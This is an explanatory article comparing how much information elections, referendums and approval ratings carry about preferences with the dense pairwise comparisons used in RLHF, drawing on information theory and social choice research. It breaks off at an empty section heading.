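# How much infrequent, coarse collective votes can teach an optimizing system about preferences

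## Votes and comparisons as two kinds of feedback

Preference learning is the problem of working out what people want from what they choose, say or rate. An AI system that acts for one person can ask that person. A system that acts for a whole population depends on collective signals, such as the elections, referendums and approval ratings that democracies produce. These are coarse votes, meaning that they are infrequent, allow few possible answers and are reported as totals. Companies that train language models instead collect dense feedback, which consists of many separate human judgements of specific outputs. How much a system can learn about preferences from coarse votes, compared with dense feedback, depends partly on how much information each contains and partly on what votes are for.

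A hypothetical country of 20 million voters lets an AI system set its taxes, spending and regulations every month. Every four years, citizens vote on whether to keep this budget system or replace it with a rival. The horizon, the number of decisions between votes, is therefore 48, and each decision includes hundreds of figures and clauses. The country also runs an assistant that drafts replies to citizens' questions. Reviewers compare its drafts in pairs 5,000 times a day, or about 7.3 million times between votes on the budget system.

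### Elections, referendums and approval ratings

| Signal | Who answers | What they answer | How often | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Citizens who turn out | Which candidate or party should hold office | Every few years | Totals for each candidate, by district |
| Referendum | Citizens who turn out | Yes or no to one named proposal | Irregularly | Totals of yes and no |
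| Approval rating | A sample of adults whom a pollster contacts | Whether they approve of the way a leader does the job | Often weekly or monthly | Percentages approving and disapproving |

Voters come closest to answering a question about policy itself in referendums, but governments hold few of them. Maskin and Tirole observe in *The Politician and the Judge* that in most democracies the public makes comparatively few decisions directly and leaves the rest to representatives. Most of the coarse feedback from votes is therefore about who should hold office.

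Approval ratings arrive far more often than votes. The pollster Gallup measured the US president's rating in separate surveys of several days each from 1938 to 2008, interviewed people daily from 2009 to 2017, and moved to weekly averages in 2018. It ended the series in February 2026, according to Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026), though dozens of other pollsters continue to measure approval. Marquette Law School's *Highest highs and lowest lows* (2026) counts 2,846 Gallup polls since August 1937, with wording that stayed stable for decades. That is about one reading every eleven days for 88 years, all on a single question.

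A single approval rating doesn't show why people approve or disapprove. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the US congressional elections of November 2026, 32% approved of President Trump, the same as a week earlier and one point above his record low (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump approval rating at 32%, nears low of 31%*). Reuters (2026) attributed his party's weakness to a surge in fuel prices since the war on Iran began in February. That explanation needs other evidence, because the rating would be the same if people objected to the war and not the prices.

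Pollsters can ask about much more than approval. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Verba (1996) describes surveys as elections "only better" because they seek out people who would have stayed at home, cover many issues, and continue between elections. He also acknowledges that the pollster picks the questions, that closed answers miss much of what people think, and that some opinions do not exist until an interviewer asks for them.

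### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning dense feedback into behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. A language model that can already answer questions produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. Developers collect many of these comparisons, storing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer each time. They then fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like that answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

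To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their utilities, u(x) and u(y):

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Suppose one of the assistant's drafts has utility 2 and another has utility 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives the better draft a 73% chance of winning the comparison. With a difference of 0 the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. If the utilities were 12 and 11, the chance would still be 73%. Pairwise data can therefore identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so even unlimited comparisons could not determine the zero point of the scale.

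Fitting applies the formula in reverse to estimate score differences from people's choices. If 73 reviewers in 100 prefer the first draft, the best estimate of the difference is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. In practice most pairs get far fewer than 100 judgements, so developers fit all the comparisons at once. For each comparison they compute a penalty, log(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, and look for the reward model with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if a model scores the preferred draft one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the result is a proxy and not an absolute measure of anything. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people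 want during optimization.

In the last step, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They quantify this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the ideal case, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward) and then rescaled, where a larger β means stronger optimization. If the choice is between two drafts that were equally likely at first and whose rewards differ by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring draft rises to 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. A small mistake in the reward model can thus cause a large change in behaviour, a danger that Halpern and colleagues stress. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) lists the algorithms PPO and GRPO, which train against the reward model, and DPO, which trains directly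 on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

To compare a ballot with a comparison, one needs a common unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The toss of a fair coin supplies exactly one. More generally, an outcome that had probability p supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes supply more. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes:

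H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads supplies only 0.15 bits because it is expected. Tails supplies 3.32 bits but is rare, so the average is 0.47 bits per flip, less than half the 1 bit from a fair coin. The outcome of a vote that everyone expects to be a landslide is even more predictable, so it supplies still less information on average.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, which is not yet how much it reveals about something else. That second quantity is mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing a signal Y reduces uncertainty about X:

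I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and a friend calls out the result, getting it wrong one time in ten. Before the call, the uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, so the call carried 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If the friend was watching a different coin, the call is just as unpredictable but carries no information about this one. The entropy of a signal is therefore only an upper limit on how much it can reveal. A close election, for example, may be very hard to predict and still give the budget system no information about the right level of fuel duty.

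A single comparison does not carry much information either. If the assistant's developers know that two drafts differ by one unit of utility but not which is better, the choice of one reviewer who is right 73% of the time gives them 0.16 bits.

### Where the two kinds of feedback differ

A single comparison, then, carries no more information than a single ballot, since both record a choice between two options or a handful. The first difference is how many answers each question gets. In four years the budget system gets up to 20 million answers to one question, while the assistant gets 7.3 million comparisons spread over a vast number of pairs, most of which get only one answer or a few. The ballots therefore show the national split between two options very precisely, while the comparisons tell us almost nothing about any given pair but cover tone, accuracy, length, politeness and whatever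 else varied between the drafts.

Even varied comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model could write, and Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must generalize to unseen answers, to unseen prompts, and from a small group of annotators to everyone else. An election does better on the last of these. Verba found that voters are relatively representative of the public, much more so than people who write letters or give money.

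Votes also provide feedback later than comparisons do. The citizens' verdict arrives after 48 budgets and applies to all of them together, whereas a comparison refers to two particular drafts and can reach the developers the same day. The delay has an advantage, because citizens have lived with the budgets by polling day, while a reviewer judges a draft before anybody has acted on it.

Votes and comparisons are also aggregated at different points. Officials add up the ballots before the budget system receives any results, and because ballots are secret, nobody can match a person's vote with that person's other opinions. The level of aggregation matters too. In the November 2026 poll, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans for Congress by 46% to 38%, but Reuters warned that the national figure does not capture the state and district contests that decide who controls Congress. The assistant's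 developers, by contrast, have every individual judgement and could keep each reviewer's judgements separate. Standard RLHF pools them anyway, treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Many developers also take a majority vote among annotators before fitting a model.

### The bottleneck argument

The suspicion that votes carry little information predates language models. Verba remarked in his address that a vote reveals hardly anything about preferences beyond the choice of candidate. Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2012), in *Democracy and Political Voice*, called the vote "a blunt instrument of communication" because, without an exit poll or some other follow-up, nobody learns why the voter chose as she did. In McMurray's *Voting as Communicating*, a mathematical model of elections, candidates cannot observe how strong or well founded the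 opinion behind a vote is, so they respond as if every vote expressed an average opinion.

*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a December 2023 essay by the technologist Bruce Schneier, develops an idea he worked on with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. It compares elections to restaurant menus, since both are "lossy", meaning that they lose information. Diners have detailed tastes and kitchens can cook a great many things, but diners choose from a few dozen dishes because nobody has time for a long talk with each table. Citizens likewise hold nuanced views on many policies and care about some far more than others, but they choose between two candidates or parties, or at best four or five. Schneier imagines an AI that knows a person's views in detail and votes for that person continually, on issues large and small. He calls this science fiction, worries about privacy, and insists that people must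 go on deliberating.

In a transcript on the website of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, a speaker criticizes voting every four years for its high latency, meaning the long wait between votes, and its low bandwidth, "just a few bits per person". The speaker considers the low bandwidth the more serious fault.

None of these statements measures the loss, and the count depends on the type of vote and on what the system already knew. Schneier's argument also assumes that people already have detailed preferences that a wider channel could carry. Verba's remark about opinions that form only when an interviewer asks suggests that on some issues there may be little to transmit. The bottleneck argument is stronger where people already have clear views, especially about their own needs and circumstances.

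### Informing and rewarding

*Democracy and Political Voice* distinguishes two functions of political participation: informing policymakers about what citizens want and pressuring them to respond. A well-argued letter to an official may convey a lot of information without exerting any pressure. A vote conveys very little information, but politicians want votes, which gives them a reason to pay attention to messages that reach them in other ways.

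Suppose the budget system already knew every citizen's preferences perfectly and could predict the result of the next vote. The vote would carry zero bits of information, but it could still remove the system from office, and a system that stood to lose by removal would have a reason to respect the preferences it knew. An anonymous survey with no consequences may teach the system a lot, but the system would lose nothing by ignoring the results. Feedback from the assistant's reviewers is closer to the survey, because it shapes the assistant's behaviour only through what the reward model learns from their choices.

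Political scientists disagree about whether elections matter more for instructing politicians or for removing them. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) describe a "mandate" view in *Elections and Representation*, in which parties propose policies and citizens decide which ones they want carried out, so the result works as an instruction. Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter of the same book, focuses on removal and distinguishes voters who punish poor performance from voters who try to pick a better sort of politician.

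What a ballot means also depends on what the voter wants it to achieve. *Pivots Versus Signals in Elections* (Meirowitz and Shotts, 2007) places voters on a line from 0 to 1 according to the policy each likes best. They choose between two fixed positions, and then two new candidates use the vote totals to estimate where the middle voter stands and choose their platforms. A ballot is unlikely to break a tie but matters a great deal if it does, and it always shifts the later platforms slightly. With three voters and fixed positions at 0 and 0.5, voters who care only about the winner vote for 0.5 if they stand above 0.25. The cutoff is 0.5 for voters who care only about influencing the later candidates, and roughly 0.35 for those who care about both. As the electorate grows, the cutoff for voters who care about both approaches the cutoff for those who care only about influencing the later candidates.

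In the three-voter case, a voter at 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than to 0. She would vote for 0.5 if she cared only about which position won, but she votes for 0 because she also cares about the later platforms. A system that treated her vote as a report of which position she liked better would get her preference backwards. Real voters may not calculate this finely.

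## How many bits an election, a referendum or an approval rating carries

The amount of information in a vote depends on which record of it is measured. A single ballot, the winner's name, the national total and the returns from each precinct (the area one polling station serves) all come from the same polling day, but the most they can carry ranges from one bit to hundreds of thousands.

### From the ballot to the precinct

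Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, count the bits in a ballot as log₂ k, where k is the number of ways a voter could fill it in. A voter who picks one of m candidates therefore supplies at most log₂ m bits. The limit is m bits if she may approve of any number of candidates, and log₂(m!) bits if she ranks them all. With eight candidates, the three limits are 3, 8 and 15.3 bits. By the same arithmetic, a referendum on five propositions collects five bits, as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out.

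A ballot carries its maximum information only if every answer was equally likely beforehand. *How to ask sensitive multiple choice questions* (2018) lists the shares of ten parties and groupings in Sweden's 2014 election, which ranged from 1% to 31%. Those shares give an entropy of 2.8 bits per ballot, compared with 3.3 bits for ten equally popular options.

The vote on the budget system has only two options. If 20 million people vote, in 20,000 precincts of 1,000 voters each, the limits are:

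| What the system sees | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|
| One ballot | 1 |
| The winner | 1 |
| The national count | 24 |
| The count in every precinct | about 200,000 |
| Every ballot separately | 20 million |

Most of the information in the ballots is lost when officials add them up. Twenty million answers become one number between 0 and 20 million, which carries at most about 24 bits (log₂ of 20 million). Doubling the electorate adds only one bit, so a two-way count of 150 million votes, roughly the size of a US presidential election, carries at most about 27 bits.

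Knowing only who won provides even less information. K two-way races have 2^K possible lists of winners, so the results can separate at most 2^K hypotheses about what voters want. Ten votes on the budget system would take forty years and could separate at most 1,024 hypotheses, the number of ways to answer ten yes/no questions about policy. Reaching that limit would require each vote to split the remaining hypotheses exactly in half.

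### Why the count falls short of its ceiling

If all 150 million voters chose by coin toss, the total for either side would typically miss 75 million by about 6,000 votes. That total would have nearly 15 bits of entropy, none of it about preferences. A precinct count of 1,000 votes holds at most 10 bits, and about 6 of them would be there even if everyone voted by coin toss. Precinct returns help show how preferences differ between places, but far less than the figure of 200,000 bits suggests.

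If people vote according to their preferences, and every level of support from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, about 13 of the national count's 27 bits concern the level of support. The other 14 reflect random variation, like that in coin tosses. But 13 bits is still far too high an estimate, because a recession or a scandal can push millions of voters in the same direction at once, and a larger electorate doesn't average out that shift as it does individual quirks.

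A simple model treats the vote share as the sum of two independent parts, a preference signal S and a nationwide disturbance N, each with a normal distribution. The entropy of a normal variable with variance σ² is ½·log₂(2πeσ²). Before the vote, the variance of the share is σ_S² + σ_N². For someone who already knew S, only σ_N² would be left. Subtracting the second entropy from the first gives the mutual information between the vote and the preferences behind it:

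I = ½·log₂(1 + σ_S²/σ_N²)

If signal and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, a national vote carries half a bit about preferences. It carries 1.7 bits if the signal's standard deviation is three times the noise's, and 0.08 bits if it is a third of the noise's. To carry ten bits, the signal's standard deviation would have to be about a thousand times the noise's. These figures are upper limits for a given signal variance, because no other signal distribution could carry more against normal noise.

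### What the polls had already revealed

A vote adds only information the system did not already have, and by polling day the system has a good deal. A realistic case requires knowing how much results change between elections and how far the final polls differ from the results.

From 2000 to 2024, the Democratic lead in the US popular vote changed by a root mean square (an average that gives large changes more weight) of about 5.2 points from one presidential election to the next. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025) gives the average error of national polls in the last two weeks of each campaign. These errors ranged from 3.3 points in the Republicans' favour in 2000 to 3.7 points in the Democrats' favour in 2020, with a root mean square of 2.5 points. Before the count began, polls had therefore cut the uncertainty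 about the lead roughly in half, which is worth about one bit.

How much the count then adds about preferences depends on how much of the 5.2 points came from preferences, which can't be determined from the totals. If preferences and disturbances contributed equally, the result carries 0.5 bits about preferences. The same formula, with polling error as extra noise, gives 0.38 bits for the final polls, so the election adds 0.12. If the standard deviation of preferences was three times that of disturbances, the result carries 1.7 bits, of which the polls had already supplied 0.95, and the election adds 0.7. These figures assume that polling errors are unrelated to both preferences and disturbances.

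The election still adds information beyond the polls because polls tend to share errors, which averaging more of them cannot remove. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries. The average error in a party's share was close to four points 150 to 200 days before the vote, about three points at 50 days, and under two on the eve. In the 16 countries with data on sample sizes, the error was 1.8 points in the final week, although random sampling would account for only 0.7. *A Moving Target?*, an analysis of 794 campaign polls from Britain's 21 post-war general elections, likewise traces a substantial part of the variation in polling error to the election rather than the individual poll.

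Someone who knew more about individual voters might learn almost nothing from the vote count. Most Americans voted in 2024 as they had in 2020. According to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), pollsters who knew who would turn out and how those people had voted before could have predicted the results almost perfectly.

Polls also reduce the information gained from learning who won, which would otherwise be one bit in an even two-candidate race. With a typical polling error of 2.5 points, a candidate who leads by one point has about a 66% chance of winning the popular vote, and the announcement of the winner carries 0.93 bits. If the lead is five points, the chance is 98% and the announcement carries 0.16 bits.

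A referendum can carry more bits than an election because there may be no earlier vote on the same question to predict the result from. Suppose that, before any polling, the uncertainty about underlying support for a fuel-duty proposal has a standard deviation of ten points, and disturbances have a standard deviation of three. The result then carries 1.8 bits, all about that one proposal.

### Approval ratings

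Pollsters usually publish approval as a whole percentage, which has 101 possible values and so holds at most 6.7 bits. The percentage is also subject to sampling error, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion who approve and n is the sample size. For President Trump's 32% approval in November 2026, a random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 1.5 points, so a poll of that size could not reliably distinguish it from his record low of 31%.

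Frequent polling makes up for some of this, since Gallup averaged about 33 polls a year. If approval varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of ten points, the first poll of 1,000 people carries 2.8 bits about its current level. The next poll, eleven days later, adds less because approval has probably not moved far. If approval typically changes by 1.5 points between polls, each further poll adds about 0.7 bits, or 23 bits in a year.

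Those bits are about approval, but the budget system needs information about preferences. A war or a price rise that lowers approval one week usually still lowers it the next, so successive readings contain much the same disturbance. Suppose a preference stays fixed all year, the disturbance varies as much as the preference signal, and the disturbances in successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. Ignoring sampling error, the first reading carries 0.5 bits about the preference. All 33 readings together carry 0.94 bits, as much as 2.7 readings with unrelated disturbances would. If all 33 disturbances were unrelated, the year's total would be 2.5 bits.

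### Millions of comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, which helped make RLHF standard in 2022, is the usual reference point for preference datasets. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but it holds at most log₂ 9! ≈ 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. The whole dataset therefore holds at most about 610,000 bits. Datasets released in 2025 vary widely in size. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons by human annotators, while Skywork's SynPref-40M has 40 million pairs, many of them judged by language models under human guidance.

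Real comparisons carry less than one bit each because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If one answer in every pair really is better, and each labeller independently picks the wrong one with probability e, two labellers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.73 gives an error rate of 16%. Each comparison then carries at most 1 − H(0.16) = 0.37 bits about which answer is better. At that rate, 40,000 comparisons could supply about 15,000 bits, and the assistant's 7.3 million could supply 2.7 million bits.

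Like a vote, a comparison adds less when the system can already predict it. If the reward model gives one of two drafts a 90% chance of being better, one more judgement with a 16% error rate adds 0.14 bits. Large datasets contain many such pairs, so the total is probably well below 2.7 million bits.

The 0.37-bit figure also depends on treating disagreement as error, as standard RLHF does. If one reviewer likes short replies and another likes long ones, and both judge accurately by their own standards, there is no shared correct answer against which to measure 84% accuracy. Each choice may then carry up to a full bit about the person who made it.

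### Bits per episode

A reviewer who compares two drafts gives one answer, however long the drafts are. Reinforcement learning more generally often gives a single reward for a whole episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this kind of training supplies a constant number of bits per episode. In supervised learning, by contrast, the model gets a target for every token (a word fragment), so the number of bits grows with the length of the text.

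In the article's own experiments, training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits, counting one bit per attempt. LoRA is a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. Even its smallest standard version added 3 million parameters to the model used. That should have been more than enough to hold the information, and this version did learn as well as full training. By the same count, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

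The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that long reasoning tasks supply less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and tasks for autonomous agents less than one bit per million tokens. In ordinary pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, each token supplies about three bits even late in the process. An episode yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. For the budget system, an episode is the 48 budgets between votes. If the winner supplied a full bit, that would be about 0.02 bits per budget.

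Researchers later tried to make the feedback denser. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 follow-up from Thinking Machines, a teacher model grades every token a student model writes. The student reached the teacher's level in seven to ten times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning had needed, and with 50 to 100 times less computation. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate teacher. The model writes a short reflection on a finished attempt, then grades its own tokens using that reflection.

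The teacher in the October 2025 comparison had already learned by reinforcement learning, from one reward per attempt. Grading every token quickly passed on what the teacher had learned from those rewards. A teacher for the budget system would first have to learn citizens' preferences from the citizens, so the comparison does not show that token-level grading could teach the system what they want 50 times more efficiently.

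Counting tokens also overstates how much information dense supervision contains. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a student on the first 128 tokens of each of 64 fixed attempts at one problem, then on the first 512, and so on up to 7,168. The student gained little beyond 1,024 tokens. To find out why, they trained on separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. Training on one block closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher on that block, and between 47% and 70% of the gap on blocks the student had not trained on. The earlier tokens already contained much of what the later ones could teach, much as one week's approval rating can mostly be predicted from the previous week's. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* adds that the teacher's grades contain substantial noise, since the teacher is judging text it would not have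 written.

### Capacity and relevance

Bits measure how much a signal can distinguish, whether or not the distinctions matter. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, deliberately limited it to transmitting symbols accurately. He left aside whether the symbols convey the intended meaning or change what the receiver does.

A few relevant bits can improve a language model substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with about seven billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised learning on worked solutions, with an update of the same size, raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain many details irrelevant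 to getting the answer right, which the model cannot distinguish from the relevant ones. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but over many attempts the features that lead to success correlate with it and the others cancel out.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, makes the same argument about training in general, that token-level learning supplies many bits about the wrong objective and rewards supply a few bits about the right one. According to the essay, the model must already be close to the desired behaviour, because a few bits can move it only a short way. The reward must also measure what the trainer wants, which the essay assumes without argument.

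The argument implies that even a coarse vote can be informative. If the budget system had narrowed citizens' wishes down to two equally likely hypotheses that predicted opposite results, a single vote could settle which was right. But the second condition is harder for votes to meet, because vote share also moves for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a recession, which would not affect whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

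Richer ballots also don't automatically improve decisions. Mandal and colleagues compare voting rules by their distortion, which is the highest achievable total utility divided by the total utility of the chosen option, in the worst case. For rules that involve no randomness, distortion grows in proportion to m² when each voter names one of m options. Full rankings carry many more bits, but their distortion grows just as fast. The bits also have to be relevant to the decision. The assistant's reviewers may supply 2.7 million bits about tone, length and accuracy, but none of them would help the budget system set the fuel duty.

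## Why millions of answers to one question reveal little about the rest

How much people's feedback helps with a decision depends on which questions they answered. A geometric model of voters makes this dependence exact. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each voter by a preference type, a list of numbers that represent how much she cares about each feature of an option. Her utility for an option is the inner product of her type and the option's features, which is calculated by multiplying each feature by the matching number and adding the results.

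Suppose two features matter in the budget country, the levels of fuel duty and school funding. A voter of type (0.6, 0.8) wants both to rise and cares somewhat more about schools. One budget has the features (3, 1) and the other has (1, 2). The question she votes on is the difference between them, (2, −1). Her answer depends on the sign of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which is positive, so she votes for the first budget.

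Multiplying a voter's type by ten would change none of her answers, so Ge and colleagues scale every type to length 1. With two features, the types then lie on a circle, and with d features they lie on a sphere in d dimensions. A question is also a direction, and a voter says yes if her type points within 90° of it. Each question therefore cuts the sphere in half with a plane through the centre, and the share of yes votes is the share of voters whose types lie on one side.

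Linearity is a strong assumption. A voter who wants a medium fuel duty and dislikes both extremes fits a linear model only if the features include something like the square of the duty. For language models, the features are the coordinates of an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text. Ge and colleagues assume that embeddings are rich enough for people's preferences to be linear in them.

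### One answer each to many questions

A fact about preferences is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Ge and colleagues prove that the average type is identifiable from one comparison per voter if the questions cover every direction. The average type is enough to find the option with the highest total utility, because an option's average utility is the inner product of its features and the average type.

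The proof begins with one voter and every possible question. Take all the directions to which she says yes, count each no as zero, and average. The yes directions fill the half of the sphere centred on her type. For each one that leans to the left of her type, another leans equally far to the right, so the sideways parts cancel and the average points exactly along her type:

average of (answer × q) over all directions q = c_d × θ

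Here θ is her type, the answer is 1 or 0, and c_d is a known constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. The constant is 0.32 in two dimensions and 0.04 in 100.

Averaging both sides over all the voters turns θ into the average type. On the left, the order of averaging makes no difference, so one can start by averaging the answers to each question. That average is the share of voters who say yes, Q(q), and the result is

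average type = (1/c_d) × average of (Q(q) × q) over all directions q

The right-hand side contains only shares of yes votes. Different voters can supply the share for each question, so nobody has to answer more than one. The argument also works if people answer with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model, though the constant is then smaller and the signal weaker.

The number of voters required is proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the acceptable error in the average type. With 100 dimensions and one random question per voter, the paper's estimator has a typical error of 0.05 after about 125,000 voters and 0.004 after 20 million.

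Results are less hopeful in other models. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that, in one such model, one comparison per user cannot reveal the population's average utility. One reason is that utilities can differ in size from person to person. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model, half prefer x to y by 4 units, and half prefer y to x by 1 unit. On average, people prefer x by 1.5 units, and about 63% choose it. But about 63% would also choose x if everyone preferred it by 0.51 units. Ge and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving every type the same length and asking about every direction. The drawback is that all voters get equal weight, however strongly they feel.

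### The same question for everyone

In an election, every voter answers the same question, so the system gets the share of voters on one side of a single plane instead of a share for every direction. This is true however many people vote.

Suppose citizens vote on whether to raise fuel duty. On the circle of types, a higher duty is at 0°, more school funding is at 90° and less school funding is at −90°. In a united electorate, every voter is at 0° and cares only about raising the duty. In a divided electorate, half the voters are at 80° and half at −80°, so they disagree about schools but all slightly favour a higher duty. Both electorates vote 100% yes, but average support for the higher duty, measured by the inner product, is cos 0° = 1 in the united electorate and cos 80° ≈ 0.17 in the divided one.

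A second question, tilted by 45°, distinguishes the united electorate from the divided one, which no number of extra votes on fuel duty alone could do. If the government asks whether to raise fuel duty and school funding together, the united electorate again votes 100% yes, while the divided one splits in half. Ten randomly chosen voters would almost certainly be enough to tell which electorate it is, since the chance that all ten say yes in the divided electorate is 1 in 1,024.

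More generally, if a share p of voters says yes, average support in the direction of the question can lie anywhere between p − 1 and p. A 60% vote for the higher fuel duty is compatible with average support from −0.4 to 0.6. The vote reveals nothing about preferences at right angles to the question. If every voter's view on school funding were reversed, the result of the fuel duty vote would be the same.

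### Opposed camps

Asking about every direction does not reveal everything either. Ge and colleagues give the example of an electorate with two equal camps, one clustered around some type θ and the other around its opposite, −θ. On every question, one camp votes yes and the other votes no, so the result is always 50–50, whether the camps disagree about fuel duty or school funding.

Every option has an average utility of zero in both cases, so a system that uses only the average would rank them equally. But if the camps disagree about fuel duty, changing it helps half the population and harms the other half, whereas changing school funding affects almost nobody. A system designed to avoid large losses for some citizens would need information about which issue divides them.

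Single answers hide this because two voters with exactly opposite types cancel out. One says yes to each question and the other says no, so replacing one such pair with another leaves the share of yes answers to every question unchanged. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, show that single answers hide nothing else when the questions cover every direction. They split the distribution of types into an odd part, which changes sign between opposite points of the sphere, and an even part, which does not. Single answers determine the odd part and leave the even part unknown. If all the types lie in one half of the sphere, for example because everybody prefers lower prices, nobody has an exact opposite and single answers determine the whole distribution.

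Two answers from the same voter reveal which issue divides the electorate, even when the totals for each question don't. Suppose two equal camps with opposite preferences are asked whether to raise both fuel duty and school funding, and then whether to raise fuel duty while cutting school funding. If the camps care only about fuel duty, half the voters say yes to both questions and half say no to both. If they care only about schools, everyone says yes to one question and no to the other. Each question splits 50–50 in both cases, but the share of voters saying yes twice is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

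Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per voter identify the entire distribution of types, not just its spread. In their proof, single answers determine the average of any odd function of the types. A pair of answers from one person determines the average of a product of two odd functions, and every even polynomial is a sum of such products.

Identifying the distribution in principle is much easier than estimating it. The number of voters needed to estimate the spread alone grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. For finer properties, such as the average of a product of four coordinates, the paper's upper bound on the number of voters needed grows with about the 14th power of the number of dimensions if each voter answers two questions, but only with the square if each answers four. Better methods might lower the bound for two questions.

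A single graded answer can replace the second question. If voters say whether they strongly prefer an option, meaning that the inner product exceeds some threshold, opposite voters no longer cancel. On a question about fuel duty, half the voters in the electorate divided over fuel duty report a strong preference for raising it, while nobody does in the electorate that disagrees only about schools. For almost every threshold, one graded answer per voter identifies the whole distribution. This result requires a stronger assumption, that the options in every question differ by the same amount, and Ge and colleagues leave open how many voters it would take.

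### Secret ballots and anonymous annotators

According to Ge and colleagues, developers of language models typically collect comparisons without keeping annotators' identities, so a reviewer who judged 500 pairs looks the same in the data as 500 reviewers who judged one pair each. The assistant's developers could easily keep those identities. Public platforms have fewer votes from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons* mentions a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

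Repeated answers are needed even without the linear model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies a single question without assuming anything about the shape of preferences. A 50–50 split could come from two camps with settled views or from people who are all undecided and pick at random. Anonymous yes/no answers reveal the average leaning but not which of these explanations is correct. If the same annotators answer the question again, those with settled views repeat their answers, while those who pick at random do so only half the time. Allowing people to abstain reveals a further group, those who have no preference but must choose a side in a forced comparison. So far, Saravanan and colleagues have tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

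Because ballots are secret, a voter's answers at different elections cannot be linked, so the votes supply only single answers and opposed camps stay hidden. Answers on the same ballot paper can be linked. In the United States, electronic cast vote records list the choices on each ballot without the voter's name. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Implications of making ballot images and cast vote records public* explains that some of these records are spreadsheets with a row for each ballot and a column for each office.

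Kuriwaki, Reece and colleagues (2024), in *Cast vote records*, assembled such records from the 2020 election into a database. According to Makaryan, in *Studying Voter Behavior in the United States*, it covers roughly 41 million voters in 20 states and has 160 million rows, one for each voter's choice in a race. That is about four answers per voter, with secrecy intact. The budget country could learn about camps in the same way by putting several questions on one ballot paper and publishing the combinations of answers as well as the totals. In a small precinct, though, an unusual combination on a long ballot might reveal who cast it.

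### Elections in which the candidates' positions vary

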